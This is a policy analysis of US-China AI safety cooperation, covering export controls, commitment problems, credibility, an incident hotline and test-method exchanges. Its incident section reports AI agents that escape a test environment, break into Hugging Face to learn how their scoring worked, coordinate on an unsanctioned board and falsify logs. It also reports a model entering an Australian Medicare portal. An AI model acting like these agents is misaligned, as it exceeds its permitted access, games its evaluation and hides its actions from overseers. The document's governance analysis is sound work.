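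Chinese officials and scholars say the controls destroy the trust an agreement would need. In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues that if governments treat every advance in AI as one side's loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult "precisely when it is most necessary". In a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said the friendly Shenzhen summit would not change America's choice of strategic competition.

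MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, worries more about restrictions on models than about chips. He fears a spiral in which each government bans the other's models because it cannot tell whether they are safe. This would be costly for American companies too, since Chinese models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models.

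He proposes that a neutral technical body set safety standards covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test every model against these standards, including Chinese models that anyone may download, and American websites would host only the models that passed. China could set up a similar system or rely on the American one. The two governments would begin by comparing how they assess risks.

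Certification could settle disputes about whether a model is safe to use, but it would not remove the concern about relative gains, because a model that refuses to help terrorists can still help an army plan an attack. It also works less well for downloadable models, because users can remove the safeguards after the audit.

### What would tell these views apart

Mistrust does not seem to have ruled out all cooperation so far. The United States and China held the Geneva talks and made the Lima statement while American chip controls were in force, and Xi welcomed Trump to Shenzhen days after Washington tightened them. But these steps required little of either country, and mistrust might matter only when a government has to expose something valuable or give something up.

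A better test is which kinds of cooperation stop after a new control. An incident channel gives neither side a lead, whereas an exchange of testing methods might. If both stall, damaged trust is the more likely explanation. If the channel opens and only the exchange stalls, the two governments are probably worried about relative gains. The AI session of 27 November, eleven days after the rule, would have been a useful early case, but it has not been confirmed.

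Changes in the technological gap would provide further evidence, although they cannot separate McGuire's view from the case for leverage, because both predict that China will accept more limits once its leaders stop expecting to catch up. If leverage matters more, Chinese concessions should follow specific American offers, and Washington could offer the licences that foreign data centres need by 17 February. If trust matters more, relaxing a control should improve cooperation even when Washington asks for nothing in return, and tightening one should push China towards secrecy and self-sufficiency even as it falls further behind.

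The case of Nvidia's H200 chip shows how hard it is to tell whether easing export controls builds trust. Trump relaxed the controls on the chip in late 2025, and the United States and China agreed to an AI dialogue the following May, which is consistent with that effect. But the two countries were also observing a trade truce, which could explain both decisions, and Beijing turned away many of the chips it had supposedly wanted.

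## Can either government make a promise the other will believe?

A government can make a promise in good faith and still have a strong reason to break it later. A partner that foresees that reason will put little trust in the promise from the start. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon set it out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), which asks why states fight wars that leave both of them worse off than a bargain would.

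### When power shifts

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two states divide something worth 1 each year, and each values a year at nine tenths of the one before. They are evenly matched today, but from next year one of them would have an 80 per cent chance of winning a war. A war would do damage worth 1 to the weakening state.

A permanent even split is worth 5 to each state. The weakening state can expect only 4 from fighting now, so both prefer the split. But next year the stronger state could demand 90 per cent, because its rival would do no better by fighting. Even if the stronger state handed over everything this year to compensate, the weakening state would get only 1.9 in total. The weakening state therefore fights now, while it still has an even chance of winning.

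In Fearon's model, the weakening state attacks whenever

*dp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *d*)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the cost of war to the weakening state, and *d* is the value of next year relative to this one. In the example, a jump from 50 to about 57 per cent would be enough.

Neither state here is greedy or misinformed. They agree on who is stronger, so better intelligence would not help. The weakening state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown, rather than an attack. Fearon thinks German leaders felt this way about Russia in 1914. Russia could have offered to restrain itself in the Balkans, but he considers such an offer so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth making.

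War between nuclear powers would be so destructive that attacking is much less attractive. Leaving an AI agreement would do less damage, so the same reasoning that can lead a weakening state to attack can also lead it to abandon a pause and race, even though nobody wants to fight.

Powell (2006) traces Fearon's different kinds of commitment problem to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. AI could cause such a shift if a country's systems began doing much of the work of building their successors. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance above 50 per cent that a country building superintelligence alone would gain a lead nobody could counter. Nobody could then force that country to keep its earlier promises. The figure is the writer's guess, and Fearon doubts that AI would cancel nuclear deterrence. But a smaller lead could let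 a country demand more on trade or Taiwan, and either power could believe it is about to weaken. China may fear that American laboratories will automate research first, and the United States may fear that Chinese chips will catch up.

Chips are also hard to bargain over because they are a source of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to give Stalin a few small islands, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union invaded. If Washington sold China advanced chips in return for a promise about testing, China could break the promise and keep the chips.

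### Washington's word

An American promise on AI may last only until the next election. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI within days of taking office in 2025. Biden had also told officials to write a strategy for spreading international AI norms, and in spring 2025 Sandia National Laboratories could not say whether anyone would finish it.

China has seen firsthand that a new American president can abandon a predecessor's commitment. In 2015 it joined the United States and four other powers in a nuclear deal with Iran. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders that the next president could end the deal "with the stroke of a pen". Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018. A year later he also withdrew from the INF missile treaty, even though a treaty carries more weight because two thirds of the Senate must approve it.

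Trump's position on AI changed during the autumn of 2026. On 24 September he expected no move towards guardrails at his summit with Xi, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In Shenzhen in November he spoke against "globalist regulation". On 20 November he told reporters that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The change favours cooperation, but because he reversed his position within eight weeks, Chinese officials have to consider whether he might reverse it again.

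The dispute between the Treasury and the Commerce Department over chips also raises doubt about who speaks for the United States. It concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 13 November that several departments had wanted the company on an export blacklist for months, but that Commerce "has the pen". Days earlier, Curi and Caputo (2026) had reported in *Scoop* that Bessent confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about it in the White House Situation Room. Commerce denied that the exchange took place. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump, asked about the two men, said that one wanted to be friendly with China and one wanted "a blow-up", and that he understood both.

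Bessent leads the AI talks with China, but he doesn't control which chips China gets. He also can't easily say what the policy is. The Korea Times' *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that he told CNBC Trump had made it "very clear" that China should get no Nvidia chip above the H100. But less than a year earlier, Trump had agreed to sales of the H200, a better chip.

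Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) think Trump will have less room to deliver what he promises Xi. The Straits Times reports that William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling a push for stricter chip controls. Commerce Secretary Lutnick has agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December, four days before the Miami summit, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

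A Democratic Congress could make Trump's promises to Xi about AI safety more credible by passing safety laws. Some Democrats want binding rules for AI companies, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reports. But Congress could also ban chip sales, which Trump might have offered Xi in return.

### Beijing's word

Xi faces no midterms and, since China removed the presidential term limit in 2018, has no fixed date for leaving office. This makes it easier for him to keep a long-term promise. He can also break one in secret more easily, because China has no opposition party, independent court or free press that could expose a hidden programme. Americans and Beijing both learned of the Megaspeed dispute from leaks, rival officials and members of Congress. A similar quarrel among Chinese leaders might never become public.

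The security services make promises even harder to believe. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support national intelligence work, so an American official can't treat a Chinese laboratory's assurances as independent of the state. The 2015 understanding on cyber theft left a similar doubt, because hacking by the Chinese army may have moved to the civilian intelligence service instead of ending.

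China has not offered to slow AI development. Trump said in September that Beijing, like him, wanted to leave the technology as it was, and that claim fits Chinese policy. Werbach quotes Beijing's national AI plan, which calls AI "a powerful engine of economic development", and Xi's call to "win advantages" in it. A sudden Chinese promise to pause would contradict this policy, and Americans would reasonably ask what had changed. Promises about misuse by terrorists are easier to believe, since keeping them would not hold back China's development.

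China has kept its trade promises in part. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, a Reuters report in The Standard, finds that China is on track to buy the soybeans it pledged for 2026 but has made only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases. Shipments of rare earths remain far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that this was deliberate. The Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once", he said, because they have "learned their lesson". Holding something back protects China if Washington turns tougher, but it also gives Washington a reason to hold something back.

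### Can the governments bind their companies?

Private companies build most frontier AI, so neither president can keep a promise about it without making those companies comply with it. The two countries approach this in nearly opposite ways.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. They promised to do four things:

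- monitor their models for dangerous abilities during training and use;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- bring in an outside auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results.

Nothing in the accord forces the companies that signed it to comply. Trump called it morally binding, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company may choose its own auditor, and the text prescribes no common way of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also sets no limit on what the companies may build. If Trump promised Xi that no American company would train a certain kind of system, he could not rely on the accord to enforce that promise.

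Washington does have some power over these companies, as it showed in June when it suspended foreign access to some models. But a promise to limit development would require power over research at home, which is different from power over sales abroad.

Chinese companies face binding rules. Werbach describes a legally required registry of algorithms and a licensing system for chatbots supervised by the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. A company that ignores the regulator can lose its product. In this respect, Beijing looks better able than Washington to keep a promise about its companies.

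The rules are less useful for this purpose than they look, though. China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public and exempt systems that a laboratory develops but doesn't release. A dangerous model could exist for months before the measures covered it. The measures also leave out the army and the security services, whose use of AI worries Americans most. Foreigners can read the rules but can't easily see how officials enforce them. China probably could bind its developers if Xi wanted it to, but showing Americans that it had done so would be harder.

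Companies that work in both countries may have to choose whom to obey. Around the start of December, American officials warned that new Chinese rules could let Beijing seize the assets of companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia. China's Commerce Ministry replied that the rules target no particular country and accused Washington of double standards.

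### Tied to trade and Taiwan

The two governments have always discussed AI alongside other issues. In September the new AI dialogue came with an extension of the trade truce, Chinese purchases of American coal and a plan for lower tariffs on up to $30 billion of goods each way, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). The truce expires on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the Miami summit. The Standard reports that in Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to "keep doing the right thing" on Taiwan or risk setbacks in the whole relationship.

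Tying AI to trade, which negotiators call linkage, can make deals possible that would fail by themselves, because a government that gives up more than it gains on AI can receive something else in return. A government that cheats on AI also puts its trade at risk. Linkage has kept the talks moving so far, because trade deadlines keep bringing Bessent, He Lifeng and their presidents together. Trump and Xi would be unlikely to meet four times in a year to discuss AI alone.

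When AI talks are linked to other disputes, they can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose an incident channel has a 10 per cent chance each year of failing because of problems with the channel itself, which gives it a 73 per cent chance of lasting three years. If it also fails whenever the trade truce collapses (a 20 per cent chance each year) or a crisis over Taiwan breaks out (10 per cent), its chance of lasting three years falls to 27 per cent. These probabilities are invented, and the calculation assumes the three risks are independent, but each added link shortens the channel's expected life.

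Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted more than the talks on safety at sea. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, yet four months later Xi and Biden made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Such a dispute can evidently stop officials from meeting even when the two presidents can still agree on a brief statement. The officials' meetings matter more for safety, because warnings and technical exchanges depend on officials.

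The events of November 2026 fit either view. The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the new chip rule, but the AI session planned for 27 November may not have. If the truce lapses in January and the AI dialogue continues, the fear that it would be held hostage will look exaggerated.

Limits on AI development would probably need to be linked to other issues, because the country that gave up more would want compensation. Warnings about accidents protect both countries, so neither needs compensation, and tying the warnings to soybeans or Taiwan adds risk for little gain.

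### What could make a promise believable?

One proposal is for each government to regulate AI at home by law before it promises anything abroad. An American law is harder to reverse than a president's remark because a new president needs Congress to repeal it. ABP Live notes that the White House accord leaves open the possibility of turning some of its provisions into law. But passing a law in 2027 would take a Democratic Congress and Trump's signature, unless two thirds of each house overrode his veto. Officials must also use the powers a law gives them. Curi and Caputo found that Commerce had added no company to its blacklist for more than a year, although it had full authority to do so.

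In China, a law would bind companies, but no court would enforce it against the Communist Party. Domestic law therefore adds more to Washington's credibility than to Beijing's. It also does not solve the underlying commitment problem, since a country about to gain a decisive lead could change its own law.

Small reciprocal steps address the underlying problem more directly. Fearon notes that bargaining over strategic territory leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer greatly changes a state's chances in battle. If states can divide a concession into small enough parts, neither has to risk much at once. For example, the United States could license chips to China in small batches, each after China had kept a promise on testing. If China stopped keeping its promises, the United States would have lost only one batch.

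The soybean purchases suggest that such exchanges can work, but Shen's remark shows how they stall when each side holds something back and waits for the other to act. They also depend on the balance of power changing gradually. If one new model could suddenly speed up all later research, a series of small steps would not prepare either country for it.

A rising state can also give away part of its new strength. Fearon compares this with classical European diplomacy, in which a state that gained territory might let its rivals gain some too, to give them less reason to attack. The American equivalent would be to share chips or the benefits of advanced AI with China, which Congress is very unlikely to support in its present mood. The LessWrong post suggests building AI that would refuse to help its own country disempower others. China would need to be able to confirm that an American system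 would refuse, which is far harder than counting chips.

Sandia proposed in 2025 that the two presidents take up AI themselves, and their summits have produced both the dialogue and the promise of an incident channel. Trump can also overrule Bessent and Lutnick, which no negotiator can do. In Shenzhen he told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". But Trump has about two years left in the White House, so China has little reason to make a concession today if the United States would reciprocate only under his successor.

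A leader's personal backing works best for arrangements that others can keep running. Kennedy and Khrushchev were both out of office within sixteen months of agreeing on the 1963 hotline, and their successors kept it. But the hotline required very little of those successors, and neither country could gain a lead by cutting it off.

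## What would an incident channel and a working dialogue need?

A promise to maintain an incident channel should be one of the easier ones to keep, because neither government gains a lead by breaking it, but the channel could still fail for practical reasons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set one up. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, which incidents would count or what should happen after an alert.

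The idea of a U.S.-China hotline for AI incidents dates back to at least 2024, when christian.r (2024) argued for one in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, within weeks of the Geneva talks that May. The idea revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes quiet discussions of an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing that May.

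The two countries already have a leaders' hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries, but neither suits a runaway program. The defence link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a preview of research at the think tank IAPS. Calls on the hotline went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American and a Chinese military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001.

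### How a warning would travel

A warning would have to pass from a company to its own government, then to the other government, and then to someone who understood it. The first step is weak in both countries. Paul Triolo told VOA that each government would need to make its major AI companies report serious incidents before the two could agree on when to notify each other.

Some rules for reporting incidents exist. According to GCSP, California's SB 53 requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", including loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the files that make up a trained model), and Chinese frameworks call for rapid reporting. New York's RAISE Act requires reports within about 72 hours, but it takes effect only on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both American laws are state laws, so state officials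 would still have to alert the federal government. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but they would start on the channel anyway because mature systems may take too long to develop.

Experts differ on what would trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a single event in which an AI system's failure, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. Their definition excludes slow problems, such as a model gradually becoming less reliable.

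Triolo's trigger would produce far more messages, most of them about minor events. Officials who exchange small notices every month will know whom to call in an emergency, but each notice also reveals something about a company's failures.

The channel also needs people at each end. Triolo wants dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with frontier developers. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because political quarrels tend to interrupt military contacts first. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, would start more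 simply, with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

The dialogue the governments have set up, which Bessent and He Lifeng lead as part of their trade talks, matches none of these designs. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary has been quarrelling with Bessent over chips. Unless the governments arrange otherwise, a Chinese warning could reach the Treasury first, and the Treasury would have to ask Commerce to interpret it.

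Recipients must also be able to tell that a message is genuine. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026, during American operations against Iran, the two countries came close to war over a fake piece of intelligence that AI had produced. Codes agreed in advance, a call back on a second line and regular test messages would make it harder to pass off such a fake as an official warning.

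Elmgren and Koh propose a standard form for messages, which the two sides could adapt from existing schemes such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents. A short form might cover what happened and when, which systems are affected, whether the program is still running, what the sender has done about it and whom to call. They would limit the channel to technical facts, excluding blame, intelligence and arguments about AI policy. Health authorities report outbreaks in a similar way, a comparison also favoured in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026).

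Even technical facts can be sensitive. If agents broke in through an unknown flaw in common software, a warning that described the flaw would show the recipient's hackers where to look. The sender could withhold the details until the software's maker had fixed the flaw, but the victim may need them sooner to shut the agents out. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful in tense periods, although its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected such information.

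Most messages should go straight to technical staff, without passing through political officials first. But Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both leaders. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have much of the knowledge about frontier AI while governments have the power to act in a crisis. An engineer may understand a warning but have no authority to order an air force to stand down. The two governments would therefore have to agree in advance which messages are serious enough to go to their leaders immediately.

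### If Hugging Face had been Chinese

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to work out how the test's scoring program operated.

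Suppose the target had been a similar platform in Hangzhou. The dates below are real and come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The last column is a guess at who would have known what in that case.

| Date | What happened | Who would have known in the Chinese case |
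|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attacked | The platform, if it noticed the intruders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | Beijing would have known of an attack, but not who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them | OpenAI |
| 23 July | A 72-hour reporting deadline would have expired | Washington, at the latest |
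| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their findings | The public |

Washington could not have sent a warning before 20 July, nine days after the attack began. If OpenAI had used its full 72 hours and officials had taken another day to check the facts, the warning would have reached Beijing on 24 July. By then Beijing would have known about the attack for at least eight days and could have drawn its own conclusions about who was responsible.

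The channel has to carry questions as well as warnings. A faster reporting rule would not have helped before 20 July, because OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. But on 16 July Beijing could have asked whether the intruders were American, and Washington could have told every laboratory running such tests to check its records that day. This would work only if the laboratories kept good records and Washington had the authority to demand a search.

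Even a prompt answer might not have reassured Beijing. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack. DefenseScoop (2024) describes an unofficial exercise with American and Chinese experts in which a faulty algorithm caused one imaginary country's weapon to kill another's pilot. The participants soon recognised that neither side would believe the other if it said the death was an accident.

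A calculation with invented numbers shows how technical help can reassure more than a denial alone. Suppose Chinese officials see a 40 per cent chance that an incident involving AI agents is a deliberate attack, and Washington then tells them it was an accident. If an innocent government would say this 95 per cent of the time and an attacker might say it 80 per cent of the time, the chance of an attack falls only to 36 per cent. Now suppose Washington also sends a list of the affected machines and instructions for expelling the agents. If an innocent government would do all this 80 per cent of the time and an attacker only 10 per cent, the chance falls from 40 per cent to about 8 per cent.

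OpenAI and American officials would most want to protect the very details that would persuade Beijing. OpenAI's records might also have been inconclusive, since the agents had falsified logs to hide what they were doing, according to VOA.

### The Australian portal

In June 2026, during another internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Based on VOA's account, Australia appears to have announced the breach after the reporting on Hugging Face, so the public seems to have learned of it at least several weeks after it happened.

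Australia is an American ally, so strategic rivalry does not explain the delay. If OpenAI knew about the breach in June and waited, a 72-hour deadline would have prevented the delay. If it discovered the breach only later, while searching old records, the deadline would have started only then. A rule could shorten a delay of this kind by requiring companies to check, soon after each exercise, whether any agent had left the test environment.

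The proposed thresholds give different answers for the two incidents, treating both as if the target had been Chinese.

| Threshold | Hugging Face attack | Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|---|
| Triolo: unauthorised access by an AI agent | Warning due | Warning due |
| Chan: serious physical or economic harm | Probably no warning | No warning |
| Elmgren and Koh: danger that needs an urgent, large-scale response | Arguable while the agents were still active | No warning |

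Unauthorised access is a better trigger for a first notice than Chan's threshold, because an intrusion can alarm a rival government without doing much damage, particularly if the target holds state data. Chan's threshold would keep the channel free for emergencies, but it would have missed the two best-known cases of this kind in 2026.

### Liu Chong's graded responses

The Chinese scholar Liu Chong proposes that the two countries agree on shared terms for AI risks and on graded responses to them, instead of one fixed red line. For example, a stray AI agent that read a few files might need a notice within a week, while one that was still spreading might need a phone call the same day. An intrusion into a power network might be reported directly to the two leaders.

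The two governments could realistically agree on some of the shared terms. GCSP finds that South Korean rules, a Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill all identify the most powerful models by a training threshold of roughly 10²⁶ calculations. That could give the governments a starting point for defining "frontier model". Agreeing on how serious an incident is will be harder, because severity depends on consequences that may take weeks to establish.

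The main objection to Liu Chong's proposal is that flexible thresholds are easy to dodge. A government would usually grade its own incident, so one with something to hide could always choose the milder grade while the facts were uncertain. Because any grade could be disputed, the two sides may also spend the first days of a crisis arguing about the grade.

A fixed line, by contrast, lets developers stay just below it, and technical progress can make it obsolete. The two countries could combine the approaches by requiring a first notice of any unauthorised entry into a system in the other country, and using the grades only to decide what happens next. Evading the rule would then matter less, because the victim often discovers the entry anyway, as Hugging Face did within days. Flexible thresholds would be much riskier in an agreement that banned certain systems, because a government that evaded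 the ban might gain a lead.

### Keeping the talks on the subject

A channel also needs a dialogue to support it, because officials cannot agree on terms and procedures during an emergency. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modelled on the two countries' military talks about safety at sea. It would develop common definitions, exchange routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists would work in separate groups. Reviews would be especially valuable after an incident like the one at Hugging Face, where investigators needed weeks to reconstruct events.

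Such a dialogue can easily stray from its subject, as earlier talks did. People who attended the Geneva meeting told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, says past efforts have turned into "energetic airings of grievances" or collapsed over unrelated issues.

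Chinese leaders now take the risk of losing control of AI more seriously. Elmgren and Koh note that Xi has singled it out as a concern, and that China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, sent people to Shanghai and Beijing before the May summit to look for common ground on loss of control. Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, say that working together on such risks "is not a concession". IST's Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the United States and China need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency happens.

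Brookings would keep export controls and access to American models off the agenda. That suits Washington better than Beijing, whose main grievance is the controls. Xiao instead asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting. Washington introduced such measures before Shenzhen. She also criticises her own side for not publishing a clear agenda, which has left Washington to shape much of the discussion.

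War on the Rocks warns that either side can easily abandon voluntary measures like these, and that negotiating them can become an end in itself. But if officials have met monthly for two years and one side suddenly stops coming, its absence may be an early warning.

### Comparing tests without passing on capability

The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could reveal a lot or very little, depending on which parts of a test the two countries share. To find out whether a model would help a beginner make a pathogen, testers might write questions, look for prompts that get the most out of the model, and compare beginners who have the model with beginners who don't. They then decide which results should delay a release. The countries can explain how the comparison works and which results would delay a release without teaching anyone biology, but sharing the questions, answers and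 prompts might teach some.

The Carnegie Endowment would keep specialised knowledge in fields such as biology out of the exchange. It also wants American officials to consult the companies closely, because company engineers can spot an accidental leak that a diplomat would miss. But companies might call a trade secret a security risk to protect their own interests.

Methods for keeping agents isolated during tests would be a good first topic for the dialogue. The July attack began inside a test, and a similar attack that began in a Chinese laboratory could reach American systems. Each country would benefit if the other ran safer tests, even if neither revealed how well its models performed. The laboratories could compare how they block outside connections, watch for messages between agents and decide when to stop a test.

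American testing arrangements would allow only a limited exchange. CAISI has agreements to evaluate models from the major American developers before release. GCSP notes that the early-access scheme Trump ordered in June centres on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing. American officials could therefore explain how they test, but they couldn't promise Beijing that they would test every American model. They would probably need a company's consent to share results from its model.

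In China, the Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments before release. But Siddiqui and colleagues found one Chinese testing body that treats hazardous chemicals as a content problem, so some of its work may be of little use to American specialists. Those specialists may have more in common with Shanghai AI Lab, whose framework, written with the Beijing group Concordia AI, requires tests for extreme risks before release.

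Xiao wants a joint technical group to meet regularly to discuss testing methods, release practices and ways of classifying risk. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic first goal was a more modest conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation might be enough to show whether a fuller exchange would be worthwhile.

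### What unofficial talks have produced

Scientists and scholars have been discussing this for longer than their governments. Brookings and Tsinghua University opened a Track II dialogue on AI and security in October 2019, and Xiao and colleagues counted 14 rounds by June 2026. The participants have compiled a glossary that sets out American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. It could help the people drafting an incident form avoid using one word for two different things, even if the two countries keep their own definitions.

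Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these talks with laying the groundwork for the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. Brookings helped run the talks, so it has an interest in the claim. They may well have made the idea familiar to officials, but the two presidents might have agreed without them.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading AI researchers from China and the West, held five sessions between October 2023 and early 2026. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five "red lines", including AI that copies itself without human control and AI that helps people develop weapons. In 2025, a broader group of 88 people from 11 countries signed the Singapore Consensus on research priorities for AI safety. These documents show that experts can agree on what is dangerous, but do not bind governments or companies.

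Yaqi Li argues in a prize essay for China Focus that research cooperation grew even as cooperation on policy broke down. In early 2025 the US government refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit, while Chinese institutions launched an AI safety research network. In March 2026 American and Chinese researchers met at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules. Li thinks the research ties survived because private foundations and universities support them, whereas climate cooperation depended on presidents and shrank when they withdrew.

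Li's examples show that the meetings continued, but they are weaker evidence that research cooperation grew, because Li does not count joint papers or compare how many researchers took part each year. Xiao, who works on the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, writes that direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become "increasingly limited", and that some may fear trouble with later travel or academic exchanges. Both could be right if a small group of well-connected experts meets more often while ordinary researchers find it harder to meet. Xiao recommends online meetings and venues in third countries.

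Li also acknowledges that little of this research reaches American policymakers. The experts who attend Track II talks mostly have little contact with the analysts who brief Congress, and American standards bodies have no formal process for bringing the glossary's definitions into their work. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes some foreigners doubt their independence. Li suggests that standards bodies appoint contacts for the unofficial talks, that governments hire some of the participants, and that other participants brief officials regularly.

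The revival of official talks in 2026 suggests how official and unofficial contact can complement each other. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but it showed little interest. Years of unofficial talks had not changed that, but Mythos did within weeks. By then, experts from the two countries had already discussed warning systems and spent years agreeing on terms, so officials had earlier work to build on.

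## What can the United Nations and other wider bodies do?

A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have helped Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered the country's Medicare portal. Like Australia, most countries build no frontier AI and take no part in the US-China talks, but they can still be affected by AI failures. Many of them want an international body to step in. Such a body could build scientific consensus, set standards, carry out inspections, pool research or share benefits, but one suited to one of these jobs may be useless for another.

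### Models from other fields

People who want a scientific body usually point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Its 195 member governments comment on scientists' drafts and approve the final reports, so they can't easily disown the findings later. But a full cycle takes six to seven years. In their Carnegie Endowment paper on a "regime complex", Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick point out that an AI report produced at that pace would be out of date by the time it was published. They suggest dividing the work among separate panels and constantly monitoring for new dangers, as the Financial Stability Board does for the world's financial system. But a faster panel has to skip some of the government review that gives the IPCC's reports their authority.

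The usual model for standards is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which operates under a 1944 treaty and has 193 member states. It audits governments rather than airlines and publishes the results of its safety audits. Its rules matter mainly because countries can close their airspace to an airline that breaks them. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI. An international body would certify each country's regulation, and members would neither buy AI products from countries that failed nor sell them chips.

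That could work for chips, or for a service run from a known data centre. It works badly for a model that anyone may download, because a file can cross borders without a government's permission. Klein and Patrick add that people use AI in too many fields for one standard-setter, and that ICAO's members are all governments, while companies know most about frontier AI. They mention as an alternative the International Labour Organization, where employers and workers have seats alongside governments, though someone would still have to decide who represents each group.

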